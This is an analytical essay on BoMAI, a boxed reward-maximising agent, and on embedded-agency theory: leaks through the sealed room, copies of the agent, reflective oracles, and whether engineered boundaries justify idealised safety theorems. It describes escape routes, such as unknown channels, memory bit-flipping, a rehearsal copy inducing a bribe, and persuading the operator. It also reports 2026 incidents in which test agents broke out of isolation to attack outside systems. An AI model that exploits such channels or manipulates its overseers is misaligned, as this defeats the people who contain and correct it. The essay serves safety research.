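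The remaining uncertainty is about whether a usable unknown channel exists. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the channel is still present in every episode or in none, unlike noise, which varies between episodes. A thousand successful episodes prove little if BoMAI has not yet discovered the channel, and once it has, each attempt to use it may be almost certain to succeed. An ε measured from known leaks would not include this risk.

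### Failures of isolation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August, found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by interest in how the test's scorer worked. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that in October, agents under test at the firm Trajectory Labs, instructed never to give up on an impossible task, tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The firm suspended its safety tests on 2 November. It said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a claim Epoch AI had not independently verified.

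These systems differ from BoMAI in almost every part of their design. They ran on networked computers behind software barriers and could act through tools, while BoMAI can only show text to a person who is locked in with it. Many agents ran at once and exchanged messages. Their behaviour came from training and instructions, and no formula limited their objective to reward within the current episode. The incidents are therefore better evidence about containment than about BoMAI's incentives. They show that capable developers can be wrong about whether an environment is isolated.

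The agents' interest in the scorer resembles the incentive that a return leak creates, since what an agent learns outside about its scorer could help it score higher. But three investigators reached their conclusion about the agents' motive in a total of six days at OpenAI, and a motive that fits the agents' behaviour in one attack does not establish what they would maximise in general.

Other incidents in 2026 involved agents with mistaken beliefs about the boundary. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes cases in which configuration errors gave models internet access, although their instructions described the environment as a simulation. An agent in that position can harm real people without trying to affect the outside world. BoMAI could make a similar mistake if its world-model left out a real leak. It would then have no reason to use the leak or to avoid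 causing harm through it.

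## Which problems of embeddedness the room answers

Even behind a perfect wall, BoMAI would be a physical part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* divides the resulting problems into four overlapping groups: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. BoMAI partly answers the problem of robust delegation. It mostly assumes away decision theory and world-modelling, and it relies on its prior for subsystem alignment.

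### Choosing an action

The problem in decision theory is to define the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. AIXI and BoMAI model the world as a function that takes an action and returns a reward. An embedded agent has no such function because it is part of a world in which it will take only one particular action.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. It then takes the five, which makes the proven statement true, because the agent never takes the ten and in logic anything follows from a false premise. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is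 true if provable, it can prove the statement. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

BoMAI cannot make this mistake, because its planning never relies on a proof about its own choice. Its world-models take the action as an input and have to give probabilities for what follows every possible action. The form of the world-models assumes the problem away, and the room plays no part.

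A learned version of the error can still occur, because BoMAI never tests an answer that it wrongly rates as worthless. The usual remedy is exploration, but an action taken as an experiment can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read source code. The interviewer might overlook a theft committed only as a random experiment, but would not hire an applicant who steals as a policy.

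The mentor's episodes have a similar weakness. If the operator knows that the mentor is writing, she may give a reward of 0.9 to a text that would have earned 0.4 if BoMAI had written it. World-models receive the history and the text but not the author's identity, so none of them could describe her behaviour correctly. The designers would have to hide from her which episodes are exploratory.

### Fitting the world into the agent

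An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold an exact model of that world. BoMAI's learning theorems nevertheless assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, which is called realisability. Realisability holds if a computer could simulate the world, which Cohen and colleagues call a "very weak assumption".

Bayesian prediction is still somewhat useful without realisability. If an agent forecasts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, its total loss in bits exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most the base-2 logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits. But BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model, so this guarantee doesn't apply to its plans.

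Suppose BoMAI's class had only two world-models, one predicting a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, while the true probability is 0.5. Each reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the first model against the second by nine, and each reward of 0 divides them by nine. The odds never settle, so BoMAI switches between the two models forever, and its forecast is always wrong by 0.4. If one of the models is non-benign, BoMAI keeps returning to it. A memory penalty cannot prevent this, because the odds eventually move far enough to outweigh any fixed penalty.

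BoMAI's design avoids one part of the size problem. A complete model of the world would include the computer that runs BoMAI, so it would have to simulate BoMAI's own reasoning. BoMAI's world-models instead receive its text as an input, so they don't have to work out how BoMAI chose that text. This works only if the computation affects the room through the text alone. If the operator notices that hard questions take longer or make the computer hotter, the rewards she gives may depend on the computation itself.

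Between episodes, a world-model still has to simulate the whole outside world. An agent might know the laws of physics and the world's initial state and still be unable to calculate what follows from them. *Embedded Agency* calls this logical uncertainty, and ordinary Bayesian theory has no account of it. BoMAI avoids it only by having unlimited computing power, so the problem of world-modelling is assumed away too.

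### Delegating to a stronger agent

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to a more capable agent and ensuring that it uses its abilities for the original agent's goals. It arises when people build an AI, and when an AI builds a successor or relies on its future self.

BoMAI avoids the second form because it gains nothing from a successor that acts after the episode. It partly addresses the first, since it has no reason to seize its reward through the outside world if the room is sealed and it plans with a benign world-model.

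Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it, remains a problem inside the room. *Embedded Agency* discusses several forms of the law. In the "extremal" form, a measure works for ordinary options but fails for the options that score highest on it. The operator's rewards may reflect the quality of ordinary answers well but be a terrible guide to the quality of the one possible text that would please her most.

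One proposed remedy is a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted distribution of actions. If scores for actions from that distribution are too high by *c* on average, the score for the quantilizer's choice is too high by at most *c*/*f* on average. The mentor's answers would be a natural trusted distribution. If the operator overrates them by 0.001 on average and BoMAI picks from the best 1 per cent, the expected error is at most 0.1. No such bound applies to BoMAI as designed, because it always takes the highest-scoring plan. But a quantilizer would need good predictions of the mentor, and the designers would be tempted to keep lowering *f* for better results.

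### Agents inside the agent

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find one that itself pursues a goal.

Malign world-models are BoMAI's version of this problem. The room does nothing to exclude them, so BoMAI has to rely on the memory penalty and the unproven Space Requirements Assumption.

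*Embedded Agency* also warns against designs that stay safe only while the main agent can outsmart its parts. The memory penalty doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to simulating the outside world however clever the simulated reasoner is.

### The untampered computer

In assuming an untampered computer, the safety proof makes the Cartesian assumption. Cohen and colleagues calculate every probability in Theorem 5 over histories in which BoMAI's policy, π^B, supplies all the actions and the true environment supplies all the observations and rewards. This excludes any history in which someone rewrites the program and a different policy takes over. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how likely tampering is or what would happen afterwards.

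For a fixed number of episodes, designers could estimate the risk of tampering separately and add it to the other risks. This doesn't work for a theorem about what happens as the number of episodes goes to infinity. If the risk is one in a million per episode and independent between episodes, the chance that someone alters the program within a million episodes is about 63 per cent, and eventual alteration is certain. The program has a positive chance of staying intact forever only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, which they don't in a room of constant quality.

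### Other machines running BoMAI

The outside world may contain other copies of BoMAI, such as ones that share its mentor. Because BoMAI is uncomputable, an environment that contains these copies may not be in its model class.

If BoMAI's hypotheses include all computable environments and mentor policies, no program can calculate its choices. If some program could, another program could be an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the answer BoMAI would choose and 1 for every other answer. A third could be a mentor who always gives one of the other answers. Both would be among BoMAI's hypotheses because both are computable. The mentor would always earn full reward, while BoMAI would earn nothing except in the increasingly rare episodes it hands over to the mentor. This contradicts Theorem 4, under which BoMAI eventually earns at least as much as its mentor.

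Suppose an operator reads what a second BoMAI has written elsewhere, and this affects the rewards she gives in the first BoMAI's room. A perfect model of the first machine's environment would have to calculate the second machine's choices, which no program can do in general. The true environment is then outside the model class, so the premise of all five theorems fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same failure for AIXI, whose hypotheses do not cover worlds that contain other AIXI agents.

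Real machines would run computable approximations, but the problem remains. An approximation that tries every program up to some limit on running time generally needs more time than that limit, so a copy of it is not among the programs it tries.

Copies also undermine the limit in Theorem 5, which keeps the true environment fixed while the memory penalty β goes to zero. If the outside copies use the same β, changing β changes their answers, and therefore the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the general point that the truth an embedded agent has to learn depends partly on the agent's own prior.

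#### A rehearsal the night before

Isolation during an episode doesn't make copies independent. Suppose that every evening the designers copy BoMAI's record to a second machine in another sealed room and rehearse the next morning's episode there. Each episode has one timestep. The two machines run the same program on the same record, so they write the same text unless the mentor takes over. The morning operator knows what the rehearsal produced, and she trusts the machine less if it flattered the evening operator. She gives these rewards:

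| | Honest text in the morning | Flattering text in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest text in the rehearsal | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Flattering text in the rehearsal | 0.1 | 0.3 |

By morning the rehearsal can no longer be changed. Flattery adds 0.2 in either case, so an agent that planned with the true environment would flatter and earn 0.3. If both machines wrote honest text, the reward would be 0.5. This resembles the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated.

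It is not clear what BoMAI would choose. The true environment includes the rehearsal's result, which no program can calculate in general. But a simple world-model can use the morning's text in place of the rehearsal's, since the two have always matched. This model predicts 0.5 for honesty and 0.3 for flattery, so BoMAI would be honest if it used it. Only exploratory episodes would reveal the difference between this model and the true environment, because the mentor's text may not match the rehearsal's.

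The same substitution can also give BoMAI an incentive to affect events outside the room. The evening operator leaves her room with a whole night before the morning episode, and a persuasive text could get her to bribe the morning operator. In a world-model that treats the morning's text as the cause of the rehearsal's, BoMAI can bring about the bribe by writing that text. The plan would work, because the rehearsal machine would have chosen the same text the evening before. No signal crosses either wall during an episode. The memory penalty counts against such a world-model, because it has to simulate the night's events during the morning episode. But Lemma 1 compares memory use with that of the true environment, which isn't in the class here.

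### Theories that weaken the boundary

Other researchers have changed the theory of universal agents instead of the agents' surroundings.

#### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent gives a bold answer with probability 0.9, and that answer earns a reward of 1. Under the second, it gives the bold answer with probability 0.1, and that answer earns 0. AIXI would assign the bold answer an expected reward of 0.5. Joint AIXI first updates on giving the bold answer, which changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so it assigns an expected reward of 0.9.

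This can interfere with learning. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, actions are 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's model never becomes permanently confident of this rule. The probability of the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero under Joint AIXI's model but stays above a fixed positive number under AIXI's.

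Wyeth and Hutter remove this failure by rescaling the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than one because the distribution includes programs that stop producing output. With this change, the model learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken. It is an open problem whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance.

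Wyeth and Hutter assume a worst-case action sequence because Joint AIXI's policy is outside its own hypothesis class. The policy may never produce such a sequence, so they don't know whether Joint AIXI behaves well in practice. They give no safety result and don't discuss BoMAI. They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about Joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs, as BoMAI also does.

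#### Reflective oracles

When two agents predict each other by running each other's programs, neither calculation ends. A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids this loop. It is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than one half?" The machine can consult the same oracle.

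A machine could ask the oracle that question about itself and do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. This causes no contradiction, because the oracle may answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold is one half, the oracle can say yes half the time, and the machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half.

A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to a reflective oracle can include worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. This addresses BoMAI's problem that worlds containing its copies fall outside its class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat its own self-improvement. A larger class of hypotheses also does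 not stop a reward maximiser from seizing control of its reward.

#### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, combines agent and environment in a single hypothesis, called a universe, that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs on both. If the true universe is in the agent's hypothesis class, the agent's predictions of itself and of everything else converge to the truth.

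Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly. In the rehearsal example, it would take its own honesty as evidence that the rehearsal was honest, and so expect 0.5 from honesty and 0.3 from flattery. The paper proves that groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. Such equilibria can include cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

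To show that the true universe can be in the class, the paper adapts reflective oracles and also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can query the predictor itself. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't reassign the probability of programs that never finish to arbitrary outputs. However, all agents that use it must share the same prior, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

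Despite that limit, they aren't myopic in BoMAI's sense, because they add an estimate of all reward after the last planned step. Under certain assumptions, they approach agents that plan without any limit. None of the paper's four listed contributions is a safety result, and its review of AIXI's variants doesn't include BoMAI. Its account of cooperation could even be a problem for the room, because an agent that reasons this way could find the overnight bribe worthwhile even if its world-model is correct.

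#### Bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes furthest in treating the agent as part of the world. In its most extreme model, the agent is some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. The world can therefore change the agent's memory and program like any other bits, and BoMAI's theory cannot represent such changes.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. *Embedded Agency* objects that the model measures intelligence from the viewpoint of a super-intelligent designer outside reality who selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent cannot take that viewpoint. Neither discussion mentions a safety result.

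### Problems and approaches compared

| | BoMAI | Joint AIXI | Reflective AIXI | Self-predicting agents | Space-time embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Assumed away, but copies still cause trouble | Treats its own actions as evidence | Still treats actions as inputs | Can take copies into account | Leaves the choice to an outside designer |
| Embedded world-models | Assumed away | Agent is outside its own class | Class includes similar agents, given unlimited computing | Class includes the agent itself, given an uncomputable oracle | Agent is part of the modelled world |
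| Robust delegation | Partly answered outside the room, untouched inside | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Represents changes to the agent but does not control them |
| Subsystem alignment | Left to the memory penalty | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Safety result | Theorem 5, under its assumptions | None | None reported | None among its main contributions | None reported |

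BoMAI is the only one of these approaches with a safety theorem, and it relies on a boundary between agent and world that the others weaken or remove. Designers might try to combine the approaches by letting BoMAI's world-models consult a reflective oracle. The class of world-models could then include worlds with other copies of BoMAI, which would restore the learning theorems' premise that the class contains the true environment.

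But an oracle could undermine the memory penalty. Between episodes, a world-model could prepare a query about next year's memory contents. During the episode, it could add the latest action and get an answer without storing any simulation. The designers would have to restrict or penalise such queries, and the Space Requirements Assumption would have to cover machines that can make them.

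## Whether making an idealisation true counts as an answer

The theory behind BoMAI is false of real machines, and its designers respond by describing a building in which it would be nearly true. The case for doing this can take the form of an argument with four premises, although Cohen and colleagues do not present it that way:

1. A theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold closely enough.
2. Engineers can make BoMAI's assumptions hold closely enough.
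3. If the assumptions fail slightly, the harm is slight.
4. An agent with these restrictions is still worth having.

If all four are true, people who want the work of a very capable agent can build the room without waiting for a theory of embedded agents.

### Where theorems hold

The draft of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* seemed to assume that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that Cohen call this a requirement of the set-up instead. An assumption about the world can be false, whereas a requirement is something the builders have to meet, and if they fail, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to their room.

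The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks the laws of physics work in much the same way. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that they describe what happens inside "nomological machines", which are stable arrangements of parts, usually with some shielding, that produce regular behaviour. A coin in a vacuum tube falls as the simple law of falling bodies predicts, but a banknote in a windy square does not, and nobody has a model that predicts where it will land. Many physicists would answer that the same laws govern the banknote and the calculation is just too hard. On either view, the vacuum makes the simple law usable, and pumping out the air is accepted as a legitimate part of the experiment.

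Cartwright was not writing about AI, so the comparison with BoMAI goes beyond her own claims. It supports the sealed room as a legitimate way to make a theory apply, but it also shows a limit on what the room can achieve. BoMAI's safety theorem doesn't predict what BoMAI would do with a telephone, just as the law that holds in the tube doesn't predict the path of the banknote.

Scientists eventually remove some idealisations and keep others. A physicist may ignore air resistance at first and add it to the equations later, and researchers on embedded agency hope to remove the Cartesian boundary in a similar way. But physicists often keep treating a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, because this most clearly shows how a gas becomes a liquid. The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin pointed out in 1985 that an experimenter can also simplify the situation instead of the description,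 as Galileo did when he rolled polished balls down smooth grooves. BoMAI's room is a simplification of this sort, but while Galileo needed his groove only when he was measuring, BoMAI's owners need the wall in every episode for as long as they run the machine.

The phrase "closely enough" in the first premise raises a difficulty, because a small departure from an assumption can barely change one result and make another badly wrong. On a flat surface, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and parallel lines never meet. The Earth's surface is nearly flat over short distances, so its curvature adds less than a millionth of a degree to the angle total of a triangle with one-kilometre sides. But two travellers who set out due north from different points on the equator start on parallel paths and meet at the pole.

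BoMAI's results differ in the same way. The most BoMAI can gain from a leak shrinks in proportion to the leak, much as the error in the triangle shrinks with its area. The theorem that BoMAI eventually becomes and stays unambitious is more like the claim about parallel lines, since even a faint leak makes one of the theorem's assumptions false. The first premise is therefore true only of results that someone has shown to survive small errors, and nobody has shown this for BoMAI's main safety theorem.

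### Holding an assumption in place

Computers depend on an assumption that engineers enforce. The voltage on a wire varies continuously and picks up noise, but programmers treat it as either 0 or 1. In one older family of five-volt chips, a component sends a 0 as at most 0.4 volts and a 1 as at least 2.4 volts. The next component reads up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and 2.0 volts or more as a 1, so 0.4 volts of noise doesn't change the value read. It then sends out a clean voltage. If each of a hundred components in a row adds 0.1 volts of noise, the error at any input is still only 0.1 volts, whereas without this correction it could grow to 10 volts.

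Digital circuits correct their voltages at every step, and nobody thinks this is a bad answer to the fact that voltages are continuous. The analogy makes the second premise more plausible, but the room has no such correction. If an episode slightly changes the operator's views or the computer's code, nothing in the design changes them back before the next episode.

An agent, unlike noise, can also search for weak points. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could repeatedly read rows of a memory chip to flip bits in neighbouring rows that it had no permission to change. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to take control of a computer. The chips had been reliable enough for ordinary programs, but not for one written to exploit them. BoMAI would look for such a weakness only if it expected to gain reward by using it, so the comparison is fairest to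 BoMAI when it expects no such gain.

Engineers could strengthen the boundary around the computer. One commenter suggested a cryptographic box, in which the program runs in encrypted form and can affect the rest of the machine only through its output. This would make it harder for the program to interfere with the system that runs it, but the text it produces could influence the operator as easily as before.

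The program is a harder problem than the room, because its algorithm is uncomputable and better walls don't bring a real computer any closer to running it. Cohen expected a practical version to replace BoMAI's exhaustive planning with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising courses of action instead of checking them all. He accepted that researchers would have to check whether each approximation made the agent unsafe, most plausibly by creating a new way for subprograms with their own goals to get in. Paul Christiano would have preferred to state what a planning algorithm can do and then show how to use any algorithm with that property. Such a result would give engineers a requirement they could try to meet, which BoMAI's theorems don't. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for the room than for the agent.

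### The wall and the wish to leave

The commenter who distrusted the wall had argued that an AI needs either a secure box or safe motives, but not both. He thought BoMAI had no motive to escape as long as manipulating the operator was easier, and concluded that the box needn't be perfect.

BoMAI has no wish to affect the outside world, and the wall is the reason, so the agent's wishes and the strength of the wall are not the separate facts that the dilemma takes them to be. A time lock on a shop's safe works in a similar way. A notice tells customers that the staff cannot open the safe for ten minutes, so a robber has little to gain by threatening the cashier. If the owner removed the lock because nobody ever threatened the cashier, the threats might well begin. The lock deters only robbers who know about it. Likewise, BoMAI has to learn about its wall from experience, which is why the design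 also needs a special prior.

A securely boxed AI still needs safe motives, because the text it writes leaves the room with the operator. A useful AI has to affect the outside world somehow, and what it wants influences what it writes. An agent with a long horizon in the same room would choose text that got the operator to act for it after she left. Cohen suspected that people's intuitions about boxing came from the AI Box experiments, role-plays in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. He pointed out that the AI in these experiments is not really boxed, because it has a direct information channel to the outside world.

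So the dilemma draws attention to a real weakness, which is that BoMAI's two safeguards are not independent, but it doesn't show that the wall is unnecessary. If a wall has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the agent behind it independently has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to do harm, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But if BoMAI's wall fails in a way that lets outside events raise the reward, and BoMAI learns of this, it gains an outside incentive at the same time. The chance that both safeguards fail can then be close to 1 in 100.

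In a discussion of how to define an AI system's real objective, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, said he would not recommend making a Cartesian boundary assumption "the fulcrum of your alignment strategy". He accepted that any boundary between agent and environment is arbitrary and that only the whole system is fundamentally real. But he thought boundaries are useful, because nobody can say what a part of the universe is optimising for without specifying which part. He proposed drawing a boundary within an isolated system, working out which objectives might fit the part inside, and then trying other boundaries to see whether any pattern resembled agency. He considered AIXI more fragile because its theory requires a particular boundary, with something infinite on one side and something finite on the other.

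Harris was not discussing BoMAI, and his point about arbitrariness applies less to a room than to a line on a diagram. While the door is shut, concrete and vacuum physically stop things from crossing the room's edge. His warning about a fulcrum still applies, because if the wall fails without setting off the pressure sensors, little else in the basic design constrains BoMAI.

### Safety at any level of power

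The commenter who raised the dilemma also thought that an AI is not safe at all unless it would be safe with arbitrarily large amounts of power. Designers whose AI met this demand would not have to identify every channel through a wall or predict what the AI might learn to do. They would also have less to fear from theft, whereas BoMAI stops being safe once someone copies its program to an ordinary server and connects it to the internet.

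"Power" can mean intelligence or the ability to act on the world. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI to stay safe however intelligent it is, but not however much it can act on the world. A telephone could be enough to give it an incentive to influence events outside its box.

People rely on many things that would be dangerous without limits. An airliner is safe only within a range of speeds and altitudes, and constitutions limit the powers of officials because nobody can be sure who would be safe without them. The airliner is the weaker comparison, because a capable agent, unlike an airliner, may look for ways around limits that reduce its reward. This makes the commenter's demand more reasonable for AI than for most machines.

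The demand seems right as a test of whether someone has solved the general problem, but it may be impossible to meet for a long time as a condition for using any capable AI. Another commenter mentioned attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, as a counterexample to the claim that reward maximisers seek power. Cohen found it very promising, but said his claim was about algorithms with a proof of general intelligence, which were really just AIXI and a few other Bayesian agents. In 2019, then, attainable utility preservation was a promising alternative to the boxed agent, but it lacked a proof like the boxed agent's, which depended on a wall.

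### Small failures and large harms

The third premise is true of BoMAI's reward but not of the harm BoMAI might do, because an exact maximiser ignores damage outside the box even when it has little reward to gain.

Digital circuits also have a point where a small change has a large effect. With the chips described above, 0.3 volts of noise does nothing, while 0.5 volts may turn a 0 into a 1. Engineers can tolerate this because such errors are usually rare and computers can repair many of them. Server memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single error and detect any two. BoMAI's designers could replace an operator who came out of the room hypnotised, but they could not reverse a successful takeover. An agent that looks for errors to exploit may also cause them more often than chance would.

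A further safeguard that stops the damage when the engineered boundary fails could repair the premise, as could an agent that reliably ignores small gains. The basic design includes neither. Until someone adds one, the boundary must make failures extremely unlikely, because even a small failure can be dangerous.

Some harm might occur entirely inside the boundary. The commenter cousin_it asked how BoMAI would avoid running internal simulations that contain a lot of suffering. Cohen replied that it wouldn't, and that someone would have to add that feature. The concern is greater for BoMAI than for most programs because its ideal version considers an enormous number of world-models, many of which simulate people in detail. Nobody knows whether simulated people could suffer. If they could, even a perfect room would not protect them, and every episode might cause harm on a vast scale.

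### Whether the boxed agent is worth having

BoMAI can only do work that an operator can reward before she leaves. Even so, a research assistant that wrote excellent proofs and plausible proposals would be extremely valuable if nobody had anything better.

Christiano questioned whether BoMAI would be the best use of the resources it needs. He suggested that someone with a great model of physics could instead simulate a person and give the simulation a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen replied that BoMAI would far surpass people well before it could simulate them perfectly, since people understand one another using very rough models.

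Christiano answered that the comparison depended on how long the simulated people had. BoMAI considers every possible sequence of actions in an episode. If an episode involves 100 choices between two options, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sequences. He bet that BoMAI would not be smarter than a group of that many people, because the group could carry out the same search and would probably think of something better. Cohen did not defend exhaustive search as practical, but he thought a tractable version could be highly competitive, because BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior.

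His reply is reasonable about the planning method, but the wall and the short episodes would restrict a tractable version just as much, and competitors whose agents learn from real results would keep their advantage.

The commenter who had imagined BoMAI recommending wind farms thought this competition undermined the whole approach. The commenter argued that Cohen had divided a system into an AI and its owners and then declared one part safe, which anyone could do by pointing to an AI's memory. The complete system included owners with rivals, and those owners would have the same reasons to seize power and take risks that Omohundro had described for AIs.

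The comparison with memory is unfair, since an AI's memory doesn't choose actions and BoMAI does. But the point about owners is good. Cohen asked what could solve a race between developers besides technical proposals and multilateral treaties, and suggested working on these one at a time. The commenter replied that many other things could, from preventing the creation of AI to creating so many AIs that they kept one another in check.

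Cohen's division of labour makes sense, because a treaty requiring developers to use safe designs is easier to agree on if a safe design exists. But it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose ten developers can build a very capable agent, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of running it without a wall. The chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent, and one may be enough for a catastrophe. BoMAI could reduce this risk if it helped people design a safe agent that needs no room, which Cohen said he would ask it to do.

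The fourth premise is therefore easiest to accept where competition is weak, or where everyone with the necessary resources has agreed to box their agents. In a close race, the owner of a boxed agent may get useful work from it and still be exposed to everyone else's agents.

### Boundaries in present-day agents

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines a similar choice in agents based on language models. Its "cut" lies inside the system, between a learned model that produces text and the runtime, the surrounding software that turns the text into actions, stores memories, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. BoMAI's boundaries separate a computer from a room and a room from the world, so the paper's conclusions apply to it only by analogy.

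The paper calls the cut between the model and the runtime "a design decision" that is neither a mistake nor a guarantee of robustness. Because everything passes between the two as text or structured commands, developers can record it, restrict the available tools and run code in isolation. They can change many of these protections without retraining the model. The model also starts with a lot of competence learned from human writing, so it doesn't have to discover everything through its own actions.

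The same narrow connection has drawbacks. The model knows about the runtime's state only if the software describes it in the text, and small changes to the format can noticeably change the agent's behaviour. A badly designed runtime can also hide a model's abilities, so a minor repair may make the agent much more capable. This makes the effects of changes harder to predict. The model's written reasoning may seem to explain its decisions without accurately describing them.

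The paper compares three approaches, which it treats as regions of a continuous range:

| Approach | Who or what mainly controls action | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services, or "boxed cognition" | People and institutions | Useful advice and checking without independent action | Persuasion, bad advice and excessive trust |
| Cartesian agents | A learned model and engineered software together | Rapid progress with tools that developers can monitor | Sensitivity to the software and errors that build up over long tasks |
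| Integrated agents | The learned system itself | Better adaptation to the results of its actions | Harder to restrict or inspect |

BoMAI resembles boxed cognition because its only output is text and a person decides what to do with it. The dangers the paper lists for this approach also apply to the room. A system that cannot act can still influence what people believe and which options they consider, and people may stop checking advice they have come to trust. The resemblance is incomplete because BoMAI maximises reward and would try to persuade its operator whenever doing so would increase its reward. The paper's examples of bounded services include Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and states its uncertainty without acting as an agent.

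The paper predicts that developers will move towards integrated agents unless there is a deliberate push in the other direction. When they train a model on the results of long sequences of tool use, it can learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, which rules in the surrounding software used to determine. This makes the agent more coherent but leaves fewer places where people can intervene from outside. The paper leaves open which approach will work best. If the prediction is right, commercial pressure works against strong boundaries even when they are technically sound, which counts against the fourth premise.

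### One room and the general problem

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also distinguishes safety engineering, which limits harm through controls on the system, from alignment, which it defines as a property of the model that carries over to new settings. By these definitions, the room is safety engineering, because BoMAI's lack of interest in outside power doesn't carry over to a room with a telephone. But the room also changes which plans earn the most reward, so it does more than restrain an agent that wants to escape.

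Someone who wants to run one machine in a particular room has to know whether it will do serious harm there while it is in use. The engineered boundary is a legitimate way to answer this question. The builders don't have to explain how an agent should reason about itself if they can keep its failure to do so from causing harm. Mine owners used steam engines to pump out water for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a general theory of heat engines in 1824. Carnot's theory was valuable because it set a limit on every heat engine, including designs nobody had built.

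A theory of embedded agents would have a similar advantage over the room. If the owners of BoMAI lengthen the episodes, let the operator read the program or install a second copy elsewhere, they must re-examine the whole safety argument. For example, they couldn't tell from the design of the wall that rehearsing each episode on a second copy can give BoMAI an outside incentive, but someone who understood how agents should reason about copies of themselves could have predicted it.

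Work on one room can still contribute to that understanding. Harris thought a good first step was to build the most robust simplification possible and then see where it breaks. For example, Cohen's work on BoMAI uncovered the memory-cell problem, which can arise for any agent that has to learn what its reward depends on, whether or not it is in a room.
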